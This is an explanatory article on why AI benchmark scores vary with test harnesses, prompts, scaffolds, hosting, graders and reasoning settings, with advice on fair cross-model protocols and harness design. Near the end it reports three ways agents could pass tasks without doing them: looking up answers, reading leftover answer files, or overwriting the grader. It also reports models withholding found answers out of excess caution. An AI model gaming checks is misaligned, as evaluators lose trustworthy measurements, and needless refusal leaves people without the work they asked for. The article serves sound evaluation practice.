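# Running the same AI assessment across many models and versions

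## What a score depends on besides the model

An AI assessment is a repeatable test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. Many assessments of language models run automatically on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually published as a single number, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly, and people compare models by these numbers. Such comparisons assume that every model took the same test in the same way, which is often false because turning a question into a score involves a good deal of software and many small decisions.

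### From question to score

GPQA-Diamond, one of the simplest modern benchmarks, has 198 items (an item is one question or task), each a PhD-level science question with four possible answers. The benchmark fixes the wording of the questions and answers but little else. A program called a test harness puts each item into a prompt, the full text the model receives, along with instructions and sometimes a few solved examples. The harness sends the prompt to an endpoint, the network address of a hosted model, with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. A grader, which may be a few lines of code, another language model or a person, then decides whether the model's reply is right. This completes one trial, and the harness saves the full record, called the transcript. After running every item, often several times each, the harness averages the grades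 into a score.

Tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a fault in a large program, need two more pieces. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools and lets it act, look at the outcome and act again. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where the model can run code without affecting anything outside. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the company's engineers point out that a test of an agent is a test of the scaffold and the model working together. (They call the scaffold an "agent harness", a second use of the word that causes some confusion.)

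These pieces affect scores by very different amounts. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, examined them one at a time. Four popular code libraries each use a different prompt for GPQA-Diamond, and their default temperatures are 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about the spread that repeated runs of a single setup produce on so few questions. The scaffold has a much larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

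The interface and hosting company used to reach a model can affect its score as much. The developer Minimax reported a 23-point gap on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one that most hosting companies offer. Epoch AI also found hosts of open models that cut replies short or enforced lower length limits than they advertised. When it ran gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, the setting for reasoning effort never reached Bedrock, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI considers faults at the hosting company the biggest source of errors in testing, especially for new models. Unless someone checks for these faults, they are averaged into the score as wrong answers by the model.

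The test infrastructure, the grader and the way trial results are combined can also distort a score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems on o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble, so its average covers a slightly different set of problems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, which by Anthropic's account gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. A model that succeeds in 75% of trials can be listed as scoring 75%, 42% (the chance that three trials in a row all succeed) or 98% (the chance that at least one of three succeeds).

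### One model, two scores

In 2023, one test harness gave Meta's LLaMA 65B a score of 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and another gave it 48.8. People noticed because the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, showed LLaMA far below the figures in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, the company behind the ranking, investigated. Its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three implementations of MMLU run on the same models: the code from the benchmark's creators at UC Berkeley, the version in Stanford University's harness HELM, and the January 2023 version in LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI.

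The Berkeley, HELM and EleutherAI implementations all put five solved examples before each question, but their prompts differed by a few words. Berkeley's prompt opened with a line naming the subject. HELM's kept that line and added "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's dropped the subject line and added "Choices:" before the answers.

The implementations also read off the model's answer in different ways. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and there are several ways to turn those probabilities into a choice among A, B, C and D:

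- Berkeley's code compares the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest, ignoring every other token.
- HELM takes the token the model would actually produce. If a model ranks the right letter above the other three but would rather write "Zygote", Berkeley's code awards the point and HELM does not.
- EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and text together, by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities.

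Hugging Face's results, in per cent correct, were as follows. Guessing would give 25.

| Model | Berkeley's code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Changing the harness can change how models rank as well as how high they score. LLaMA 65B leads Falcon 40B by 6.6 points in HELM but trails it by 3.9 in EleutherAI's harness. Going from 7 to 65 billion parameters raises LLaMA's score by about 30 points in HELM and about 15 in EleutherAI's harness. From HELM to EleutherAI's harness, LLaMA 7B's score hardly changes and the weakest models' scores rise, so no fixed correction would convert one harness's scores into the other's. Each implementation used its own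 wording and scoring method, so the experiment can't separate their effects on LLaMA 65B's 15-point drop. EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote their MMLU code to match Berkeley's, so LLaMA 65B's score of 48.8 applies only to the earlier version of the harness.

### Model, protocol and environment

Everything a tester decides about how to give and score a test makes up the protocol: prompts, settings, tools, limits, graders and the treatment of errors. The environment is whatever the trial runs on, from the sandbox to the hosting company's machines. A score $S$ then depends on a model, a protocol $p$ and an environment $e$. Suppose one paper reports model A under $p_1$ and $e_1$, and another reports model B under $p_2$ and $e_2$. The difference between their scores splits into two parts:

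$$S(A,p_1,e_1)-S(B,p_2,e_2)=\underbrace{S(A,p_1,e_1)-S(B,p_1,e_1)}_{\text{difference between models}}+\underbrace{S(B,p_1,e_1)-S(B,p_2,e_2)}_{\text{difference between tests}}$$

With LLaMA 65B, A and B are the same model, so the difference between models is zero and all 14.9 points come from the tests. With two different models, nobody can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the test without rerunning one model under the other's conditions. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper that introduced HELM, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) concluded that they had to control how they adapted the language model to each task, because the model was what they wanted to measure.

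Holding $p$ and $e$ fixed removes the difference between tests, but the remaining difference still depends on the protocol. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) gave several models the harder part of ARC, a school science exam, in two common formats. In the "cloze" format, the model sees only the question, and the code compares the probabilities of the answer texts. In the format that MMLU made standard, the model sees lettered options, and the code compares the probabilities of the letters. Moving from cloze to letters raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% and lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%, roughly the level of guessing. The gap between the two models was therefore 19 points with cloze and 55 with letters, although both comparisons were properly controlled. Biderman and colleagues examined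 GPT-NeoX's outputs and found that it failed to follow the lettered format. The 55-point gap therefore reflects both knowledge of science and familiarity with a style of exam, in unknown proportions.

The environment a model runs in is harder to hold fixed than the protocol. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guidebook from a team at Hugging Face, lists four things that change results even when the code is identical: the hardware, the software library that runs the model, the number of prompts processed at once, and the numerical precision of the model's parameters. A tester who rents access to a model through an endpoint may control none of these, and the provider can replace the model without changing its name.

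### What people want to compare

Most readers want to compare models from different developers. A buyer wants to know whether OpenAI's model or Google's will do a job better, and a regulator wants to know whether two developers' safety results mean the same thing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement as one use of evaluations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. Differences between tests can badly distort comparisons between developers, because each developer publishes scores from its own setup and has a strong incentive to report high ones. "Evaluations are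 not just scorecards: they are advertisements," Biderman and colleagues write. Google's paper on Gemini reported 71.8% on MMLU, while outside researchers got 65.22%, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). Stanford's researchers complain that developers often reveal too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat the test.

Before releasing an update, a developer wants to know whether the new version of a model still does everything its predecessor did. Anthropic recommends testing this with a suite of tasks that the current system passes almost every time, so that any drop signals a fault. Customers need the same check when they change models, and Anthropic says teams with such tests can switch in days, while teams without them need weeks. Even when one company does all the testing, the protocol can change along with the model. Epoch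 AI found that OpenAI's published test code gives its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant, but gives its reasoning models no such instruction.

Researchers compare models of different sizes within one family. Training a large model is expensive, so developers train small ones first, test them, and extrapolate to choose training data and methods. The slope of scores against model size matters more here than any single score, and in the LLaMA results one harness cut that slope in half. Question format is a particular hazard. Open Evals reports that models learn to handle lettered options only after extensive training, and recommends the cloze format for small experiments. A sudden jump in scores between two sizes on a lettered exam may show only that the larger model has learned to answer with a letter.

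### From one-off scripts to shared harnesses

Many scores do not match because, early on, every laboratory that wanted to use a benchmark rewrote the released code for its own models. Biderman and colleagues compare this process to a game of telephone. Many popular benchmarks are older than the practice of testing a model by prompting it, so they had no official code for that use. Laboratories also often tested their models on different datasets. In 2022, Liang and colleagues found that the leading models had been tested, on average, on 17.9% of the 16 core tests in their study. The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no dataset in common.

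EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which dates from around 2021, gathered many benchmarks in one program, so a paper could name a software version instead of describing its setup. HELM, which followed in November 2022, ran 30 models from 12 organisations with the same prompts and raised coverage of the core tests to 96.0%. This cost $38,001 in fees to commercial providers and took about 19,500 GPU hours. The UK AI Security Institute released *Inspect*, which also handles scaffolds and sandboxes, in May 2024. Testers can rerun an Inspect assessment on another company's model by changing one argument in the command.

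A shared harness makes scores comparable, but it also lets developers tune their models to its prompt format. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran on EleutherAI's software, ranked more than 11,000 models before Hugging Face archived it. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers trained their models to suit the exact separators in the leaderboard's prompts.

As of 2026, the field has not settled on one program for running assessments. HELM stopped adding features and leaderboard results on June 1, though volunteers still maintain the code, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science names Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples of frameworks for outside testers, and Hugging Face maintains a suite called Lighteval. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes HELM, Inspect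 and LM Evaluation Harness as widely used but incompatible in how they store results. LM Evaluation Harness is still under active development. The notes to its May 2026 release (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *lm-evaluation-harness*) list repairs to code that had corrupted answers containing brackets in GPQA and had dropped the body of the question in RACE, a reading test. The same model may therefore get different RACE scores before and after that update.

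## Deciding what to hold constant and what to adapt to each model

Giving every model the same protocol makes a comparison fair in one sense, but a protocol can suit one model better than another. In AssistantBench, a test of multi-step web research, agents are instructed not to guess. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1. These models declined to answer even after finding the right information, because they weren't sure it was enough. A gap in scores between Opus 4.1 and a model more willing to answer when unsure therefore reflects both research skill and how each model interprets the instruction. A tester could reword the instruction for Opus 4.1, but then the two models would not be taking the same test.

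### Common and best-effort protocols

With the environment held fixed, a tester can measure the lead of model A over model B in two ways:

$$D_{\text{common}}=S(A,p)-S(B,p)$$

$$D_{\text{best}}=\max_{p\in P_A}S(A,p)-\max_{p\in P_B}S(B,p)$$

$D_{\text{common}}$ uses one protocol $p$ for both models. $D_{\text{best}}$ uses each model's best result from the protocols the tester tried on it, $P_A$ for model A and $P_B$ for model B. A regulator who asks whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs the best result, because an attacker won't stop at the default prompt. But trying more protocols can raise a model's best result and never lower it, so $D_{\text{best}}$ also depends on how hard the tester worked on each model. If a developer tunes its own model for a month and a rival's for an afternoon, part of any lead it finds will come from the extra tuning.

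In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that every model must always be scored with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. How testers draw out the answers, through prompts and settings, depends on their aim. They should hold the prompt constant to learn how it works across models, but adapt it to each model to learn what that model is capable of, since a failure under an unsuitable prompt reveals little about the model. Scoring has to stay the same even when prompts vary because a more lenient grader raises a model's score without changing its answers, whereas a better prompt changes the answers themselves.

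The guidance also calls for protocols that resemble real use, and sometimes that is enough to decide what to hold constant. A company choosing a model for its customer-service desk can test every candidate with the prompts and tools it already has. If that setup favours one candidate, that candidate will have the same advantage in actual use.

### Which items to tune on

Adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do is known as elicitation. It goes wrong when testers tune on the items they later report. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each measured score carries an independent random error of about 2 points. The luckiest of the ten will look about 3 points better than it is. The Network ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the items into three sets that share nothing:

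- an exploratory set of 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading the answers
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which testers don't look at until tuning is over and which alone supplies the reported score

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of items in each set matters more. GPQA-Diamond has 198 items, so the evaluation set would hold 40 to 59 of them. For a model that answers 75% correctly, the standard error of the score is about 3 percentage points on the full benchmark and 6 on 50 items. On a benchmark this small, a tester may do better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep all 198 for the final score.

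The Network also wants testers to record every setting they try, which ones they discard, and why. Without this record, readers of a comparison between models can't tell whether each model got a similar amount of attention.

### Prompt and temperature

The four GPQA-Diamond implementations that Epoch AI compared ask the same questions as follows:

| Library | Request to the model | Standing instruction | Default temperature |
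|---|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness (EleutherAI) | Choose the correct answer, thinking step by step | None | 0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Think step by step, then give the letter on the last line in a fixed format | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Give the letter of the final answer | None | 1 |
| openbench (Groq) | Give the letter on the last line in a fixed format | Be a helpful assistant | 0.5 |

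The spread in gpt-oss's scores across prompts and temperatures, from 74% to 80%, was not statistically significant. Each score on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 4, so a 6-point gap could easily arise by chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a real effect of a few points, and it covered only one family of models. Still, it suggests that using the same prompt for every model does little to lower a modern reasoning model's score on a simple set of questions. This isn't true of older models, since exam format had a large effect on GPT-NeoX.

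An evaluation library can also change the prompt for particular models without the tester noticing. OpenAI's simple-evals, for example, gives Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a long system prompt of their own. Testers who want to use the same prompt for every model have to check what the library sends to each one.

Temperature is hard to standardise across models. Some hosting companies don't support every sampling setting, so there may be no single value that works for all the models in a comparison. Even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt can produce different answers, because the output can depend on how many prompts the provider processes at once. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, left temperature at each provider's default, which is sensible if the tester records the value and runs each item several times.

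### Reasoning effort

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. The Network expects higher effort to generally improve performance but at a higher price, with an especially strong trade-off in fields such as advanced mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues, however, found that more reasoning produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. They ran o4-mini at low and high effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 with reasoning off and on high, across several benchmarks and scaffolds.

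The paper's abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, which is too strong, because the 21 comparisons without a gain include ties. If reasoning made no difference, chance would produce about 18 comparisons without a gain, and slightly more with ties. The result therefore fits "no consistent benefit" better than "harm". The high setting was also modest. For the Claude models it meant 4,096 tokens of reasoning, the default in LiteLLM, the library that passed requests to the providers.

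Newer results support the usual expectation that more reasoning improves performance, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that all three of its GPT-5.6 models improved strongly with more reasoning on ExploitGym, a benchmark that researchers at UC Berkeley created with OpenAI and other laboratories. Nobody has rerun the 36 comparisons on these models, so the change could come from better models, larger reasoning budgets or the kind of task. The highest reasoning setting may not give a model's best result, so a tester who wants that result can compare settings on the tuning set.

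A common effort setting is difficult to define. OpenAI doesn't publish how many tokens its "high" setting allows, so nobody can match it to the 4,096 tokens of the Claude runs. Default settings also differ. Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its default of medium and Claude Opus 4.6 at its default of high, and they warn that public leaderboards often show GPT-5.4 at extra-high. It is better to run each model at several levels and report the scores alongside the tokens or money used. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. Readers need the costs as well as the scores to decide whether GPT-5 is the better choice for their budget.

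### Token and time limits

An output limit that is ample for one model can cut off another before it finishes reasoning. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to take GPQA-Diamond properly. Under a common cap of 32,000, some of its responses would be left unfinished and marked wrong, while a terser model would be unaffected.

Time limits raise a similar problem. Shi and colleagues built Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks. They state the limits in each task's instructions (for example, an hour, one processor and 2 GB of memory) so that an agent can plan around them. They typically set the time limit at 1.2 times what the fastest leading model had needed, or at up to three hours if every model had failed. Of 1,476 trials, 453 ran out of time without an answer. This happened in 36.7% of trials for the six lower-scoring models and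 18.7% for the three highest-scoring ones.

Those six models also ran through OpenRouter, while the top three ran on their developers' own servers. Slow hosting, as well as slow problem-solving, may therefore explain part of the difference. For hosted models, a shared limit on tokens or spending is fairer than one on minutes, with a long time limit to stop trials that hang.

### Tools and scaffold

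The evidence on how much the scaffold matters appears to conflict. Epoch AI reported shifts of up to 11 and 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, which suggest a large effect, but Shi and colleagues concluded that the model matters about five times as much as the scaffold.

Their study is the largest of its kind. They used Harbor, a shared test harness, to run eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Every model worked with two scaffolds. One was Terminus-2, which accepts any model and lets it act only by typing commands. The other was the developer's own product: Codex for the GPT models, Claude Code for Claude and Gemini CLI for Gemini. Three trials of each combination used 226 billion tokens and more than $300,000 of computing. Shi and colleagues then fitted this equation to the results:

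$$s_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{model}(i)}+\beta_{\text{scaffold}(i)}+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of combination $i$ on benchmark $j$, $u_j$ adjusts for the benchmark's difficulty, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the residual. The model coefficients span 45.1 points on a 100-point scale, from the weakest model to the strongest. This range is 5.2 times that of the scaffold coefficients, which span 8.7 points from Terminus-2 to Codex.

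Epoch AI's figures and this ratio measure different things. Epoch AI held the model fixed and reported the largest change on one benchmark. Shi and colleagues averaged over 54 benchmarks, where a scaffold's gains on some tasks can offset its losses on others, and compared that average with the difference between models. A scaffold can change GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by 11 points and still matter less, on average, than the choice between a small model and a large one.

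The ratio also depends heavily on which models are in the study. GPT-5-nano, a very small model, sits 21 points below the next weakest and stretches the range. Few people are choosing between GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding up the published coefficients for the three flagship models gives these fitted average scores:

| Model | With Terminus-2 | With its developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
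| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.9 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9 | 64.6 |

With Terminus-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.4 by 10.6 points. With each developer's own scaffold, the lead shrinks to 2.4 points, too little to rank the two given standard errors of about 2 points on the coefficients. These averages are approximate because the equation has no term for how well a particular model and scaffold work together, so GPT-5-nano gets the same estimated benefit from Codex as GPT-5.4. Still, the flagship models span 10.6 points and the scaffolds 8.7, so for close competitors the scaffold matters about as much as the model.

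Other experiments suggest that the missing term is important. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. The better scaffold can even differ between versions of one model. Batzner and colleagues looked at results for Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computations in research papers. Replacing the benchmark's own scaffold with Claude Code substantially raised one version's accuracy and lowered the other's. No single scaffold is neutral for these models, so a tester can't remove the problem by choosing one carefully.

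Models tend to do better with their own developer's scaffold. On Harbor-Index, GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% of tasks with Codex and 19.5% with Terminus-2, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20.7% with Claude Code and 15.9% with Terminus-2. Three open models (GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3) did slightly worse with Claude Code than with Terminus-2, but only by one or two tasks each. Part of the benefit comes from tools, since Terminus-2 has no built-in way to view images or search the web.

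Using a general-purpose scaffold can also reduce accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared one with scaffolds built for particular benchmarks. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, although the general one was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. It warns that tailoring the scaffold to each model risks tuning to the test.

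### Graders and simulated users

Using one grader for every model is simple when the grader is code that runs unit tests. When the grader is another language model, testers also have to keep its version and instructions the same. The Network advises checking the grader's verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample. That sample should include answers from every model under test, since a grader can be accurate on average and still overrate answers in one model's style. If testers refine the rubric after reading early answers, they have to regrade every model's answers with the final version.

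Some benchmarks also use a language model to play a person. In tau-bench, a second model plays the customer, and Epoch AI reports that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the score. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it used GLM-4.6 as both agent and customer, which did no harm because the model was the same throughout. If a comparison of different models used each model in both roles, each agent would face a different customer.

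Scoring also includes deciding how to treat errors. Shi and colleagues rerun a trial if a provider's outage or a broken sandbox spoiled it, but not if the agent ran out of time or refused the task. Testers need to decide in advance how to handle refusals, because a model whose developer has switched on strict safeguards may score badly on a cybersecurity test that it could pass without them. The Network therefore asks testers to report whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

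### When the unit of measurement differs

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, is an example of a score whose unit changes with the model. The tester takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, adds up the negative logarithms to get a total $L$, and divides by the number of units $N$ in the text:

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{L/N}$$

Lower is better. The units can be tokens, words or bytes, and papers often don't specify which. Batzner and colleagues worked out two versions for two models on WikiText, a standard collection of text, using the same total $L$ for both versions:

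| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

Llama's perplexity is 8.79 per word in one paper and 5.47 per token in another, and a reader who missed the difference in units might conclude that the model had got worse. Using perplexity per token throughout doesn't solve the problem, because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Dividing the logarithm of the per-word figure by that of the per-token figure gives the number of tokens per word, which is 1.28 for Llama and 1.05 for OPT. Llama's total loss is spread over more tokens, which lowers its average. OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times as high per word. Words and bytes don't depend on the tokenizer, so either allows a fair comparison if every model predicts the same text. LM Evaluation Harness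 reports perplexity per word and per byte, while the scripts behind some well-known papers on compressing models report it per token.

The issue became topical on November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own measurements, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes as based on code kept out of training. Under the proposal, developers would share limits on development, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could monitor AI systems better.

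The same day, David Manheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive per-token comparison would make them look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right about the adjustment. Measuring per byte is enough, and *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* offers another method, which converts scores to a common tokenization.

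Perplexity describes the base model, before the later training that turns it into a product. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimated how quickly openly released reasoning models improve when base perplexity stays the same. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Two models with equal perplexity can therefore differ considerably in ability.

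### A protocol for one test on four models

Suppose a tester wants to compare GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on 500 software-repair tasks, each with hidden tests that decide whether the repair works. Reporting a common setup and a best-effort setup side by side costs more than choosing one, but it answers both questions. The settings might be:

| Setting | Common setup | Best-effort setup |
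|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One template for all | Chosen for each model on the tuning set |
| Temperature | Provider's default, recorded | Provider's default or a tuned value |
| Reasoning effort | Developer's default, recorded | The best level on the tuning set |
| Scaffold and tools | mini-SWE-agent, command line only | The best of several, including the developer's own |
| Token and spending limit | Same for all, stated in the prompt | Same for all, but higher |
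| Time limit | Three hours, as a backstop | Three hours, as a backstop |
| Internet access | Off | Off |
| Grading and treatment of errors | Hidden tests and one written policy | Identical to the common setup |

The work then runs in this order:

1. Write down the settings, the grading policy and the comparisons of interest before running anything.
2. Set aside 5 tasks for exploration, 150 for tuning and 345 for evaluation. The Network's usual proportions would leave only 100 to 150 for evaluation. At a score of 50%, 345 tasks give a standard error of 2.7 points, against 4.2 for 145. Keep tasks from the same code repository together, so that tuning doesn't reveal anything about the evaluation tasks.
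3. Give each model the same tuning allowance: six configurations, one of them the common setup, with one trial per task. For four models this comes to 3,600 trials. Kimi K2.6 has to try more than one company's scaffold, given its results with Claude Code on Harbor-Index.
4. Freeze the best configuration for each model. Run both setups on the evaluation tasks three times, which takes 8,280 trials.
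5. Publish for each model the common score, the best-effort score, the difference between them, the tokens and money spent, and the list of configurations tried.

If one model leads in both columns by more than the random error, the claim that it is better at these tasks doesn't depend on the setup. If it leads in only one, the claim has to specify the setup, as it would for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in the Harbor study. A large difference between a model's two scores means the common setup lowered its score, and the transcripts may show how. The best-effort score may still underestimate what the model can do, since a seventh configuration might have scored higher.

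## Building software that runs every test on every model

A short script is enough to run one set of repair tasks on four models, but running dozens of benchmarks takes more planning because they come in incompatible formats. One might be a table of questions, another a collection of code repositories with hidden tests, and another a set of simulated apps. Many scaffolds also work only with the models they were built for. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up a single agent benchmark could take one person a week.

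If every agent needs its own connection to every benchmark, $m$ benchmarks and $n$ agents need up to $m \times n$ integrations. A common form in the middle reduces this to $m+n$. Each benchmark gets one adapter, a piece of code that translates it into the common form, and each agent gets one connection to that form. Harbor, the test harness behind the 54-benchmark study, supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks in May 2026, according to Shi and colleagues. (Harbor's "agents" are scaffolds such as Codex, each of which then calls a model.) With 80 benchmarks, the arithmetic is:

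$$80\times 22=1{,}760\ \text{pairings}\qquad 80+22=102\ \text{integrations}$$

A 23rd agent would need 80 more integrations under the first approach and one under the second. The saving is smaller in practice, since nobody would connect all 1,760 pairs, and an adapter takes more work than a single connection because it has to support agents its author never tried.

Adapters also make scores easier to compare, because every separately written connection is another chance to change a prompt or scoring rule by accident. Before adapters were common, few people attempted matched comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of their nine benchmarks had ever been run with the same scaffold on four or more of the models they studied.

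### The parts of a test harness

Most test harnesses divide the work among seven parts, so that a change to one leaves the others alone:

| Part | Job | What the other parts can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | Holds the instruction, the starting files and the correct answer or tests | Each benchmark's file formats |
| Model interface | Translates a standard request for each company's service, and the reply back | Differences between companies' services |
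| Scaffold | Gives the model tools and runs its loop of actions | How the agent works internally |
| Sandbox | Runs the model's code in isolation, with fixed software versions | The tester's own machine and other trials |
| Grader | Decides whether the result is right | Each benchmark's scoring rules |
| Log store | Keeps transcripts, settings, errors and costs | How anyone will analyse the results |
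| Scheduler | Decides when and where each trial runs | The number of machines available |

The core of the program is then a short loop:

```
for task in tasks:
    for model in models:
        for repeat in 1..3:
            key = (task.version, model.snapshot, protocol.version, repeat)
            if log.has(key): continue            # finished before a crash
            box = start_sandbox(task.environment)
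            result = scaffold.run(task.instruction, model, box, protocol.limits)
            grade = grader.check(task.tests, result)   # in a separate sandbox
            log.save(key, result.transcript, grade, result.errors, result.cost)
```

Adapters hold everything specific to Claude or SWE-bench, so the loop contains no company or benchmark names and every model goes through the same lines of code. The key records exactly what ran, so the tester can restart after a crash and later find which results a change has made obsolete.

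In real harnesses, the parts are less cleanly separated. The model interface needs constant attention because companies change their services without warning. OpenAI stopped accepting one setting for o3 and o4-mini, which broke several of the scaffolds Kapoor and colleagues were using. LiteLLM, which passed on their requests, didn't support reasoning for GPT-5 at first. A tester who missed that would have measured GPT-5 without reasoning and attributed the results to the model.

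Two parts that each work correctly can also conflict. The AssistantBench instructions tell the agent to return a blank answer if it can't find the information. The scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues used told it to return an answer anyway and mark a separate field "false". Some models therefore answered by explaining why they were abstaining, which the grader treated as a wrong answer. A tester can catch such conflicts by reading the complete prompt that reaches the model, including the text that the benchmark and the scaffold add.

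The grader needs the strictest separation. While building adapters, Shi and colleagues found three ways for an agent to get a passing score without doing the task:

- It could look up the answer in the public copy of the dataset, if it had internet access and the instruction revealed the item's identifier.
- It could read answer files that someone had left in the sandbox.
- It could overwrite the grading software, if the grader ran in the same sandbox.

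Harbor's reviewers now require restricted internet access, hidden identifiers or a separate grader, depending on the problem. The common format sometimes causes problems. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, includes a tool that simulates a user's actions. Harbor can't run this tool outside the agent's workspace, so the adapter copies the tool and its tests into the workspace, where an agent could in principle read them.

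### Three designs and a fourth for unfinished models

**Inspect**, from the UK AI Security Institute, builds each test from a dataset, one or more solvers and a scorer. The institute's introductory example is the Sally-Anne test, which asks where a person will look for an object that someone else moved while that person was out of the room. The dataset contains stories and the correct locations. Three solvers run in turn: the first tells the model to reason step by step, the second collects its answer, and the third has it criticise and revise that answer. The scorer uses a language model to judge the answers because they are free text. Solvers can range from a single call to the model to a full scaffold, so Inspect can run both quizzes and agent tasks.

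According to its documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect AI* can also run a whole set of tests and retry the ones that fail. A separate command regrades a finished run from its saved log, so testers who correct a grader can update every model's score without paying for new answers.

**Harbor** packages each task as an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. For a software repair, these are a description of the fault, a container with the faulty code, hidden tests and a repair known to work. The solution lets a tester check that the task is possible and that the grader accepts a correct answer. Harbor runs everything in containers, even the multiple-choice benchmark GPQA-Diamond, where the agent writes the letter of its answer to a file. Running a benchmark this way can change what it measures. For example, models normally answer the logic and mathematics puzzles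 in Reasoning Gym directly, but in Harbor the agent can write code to find the answer, and scores are substantially higher.

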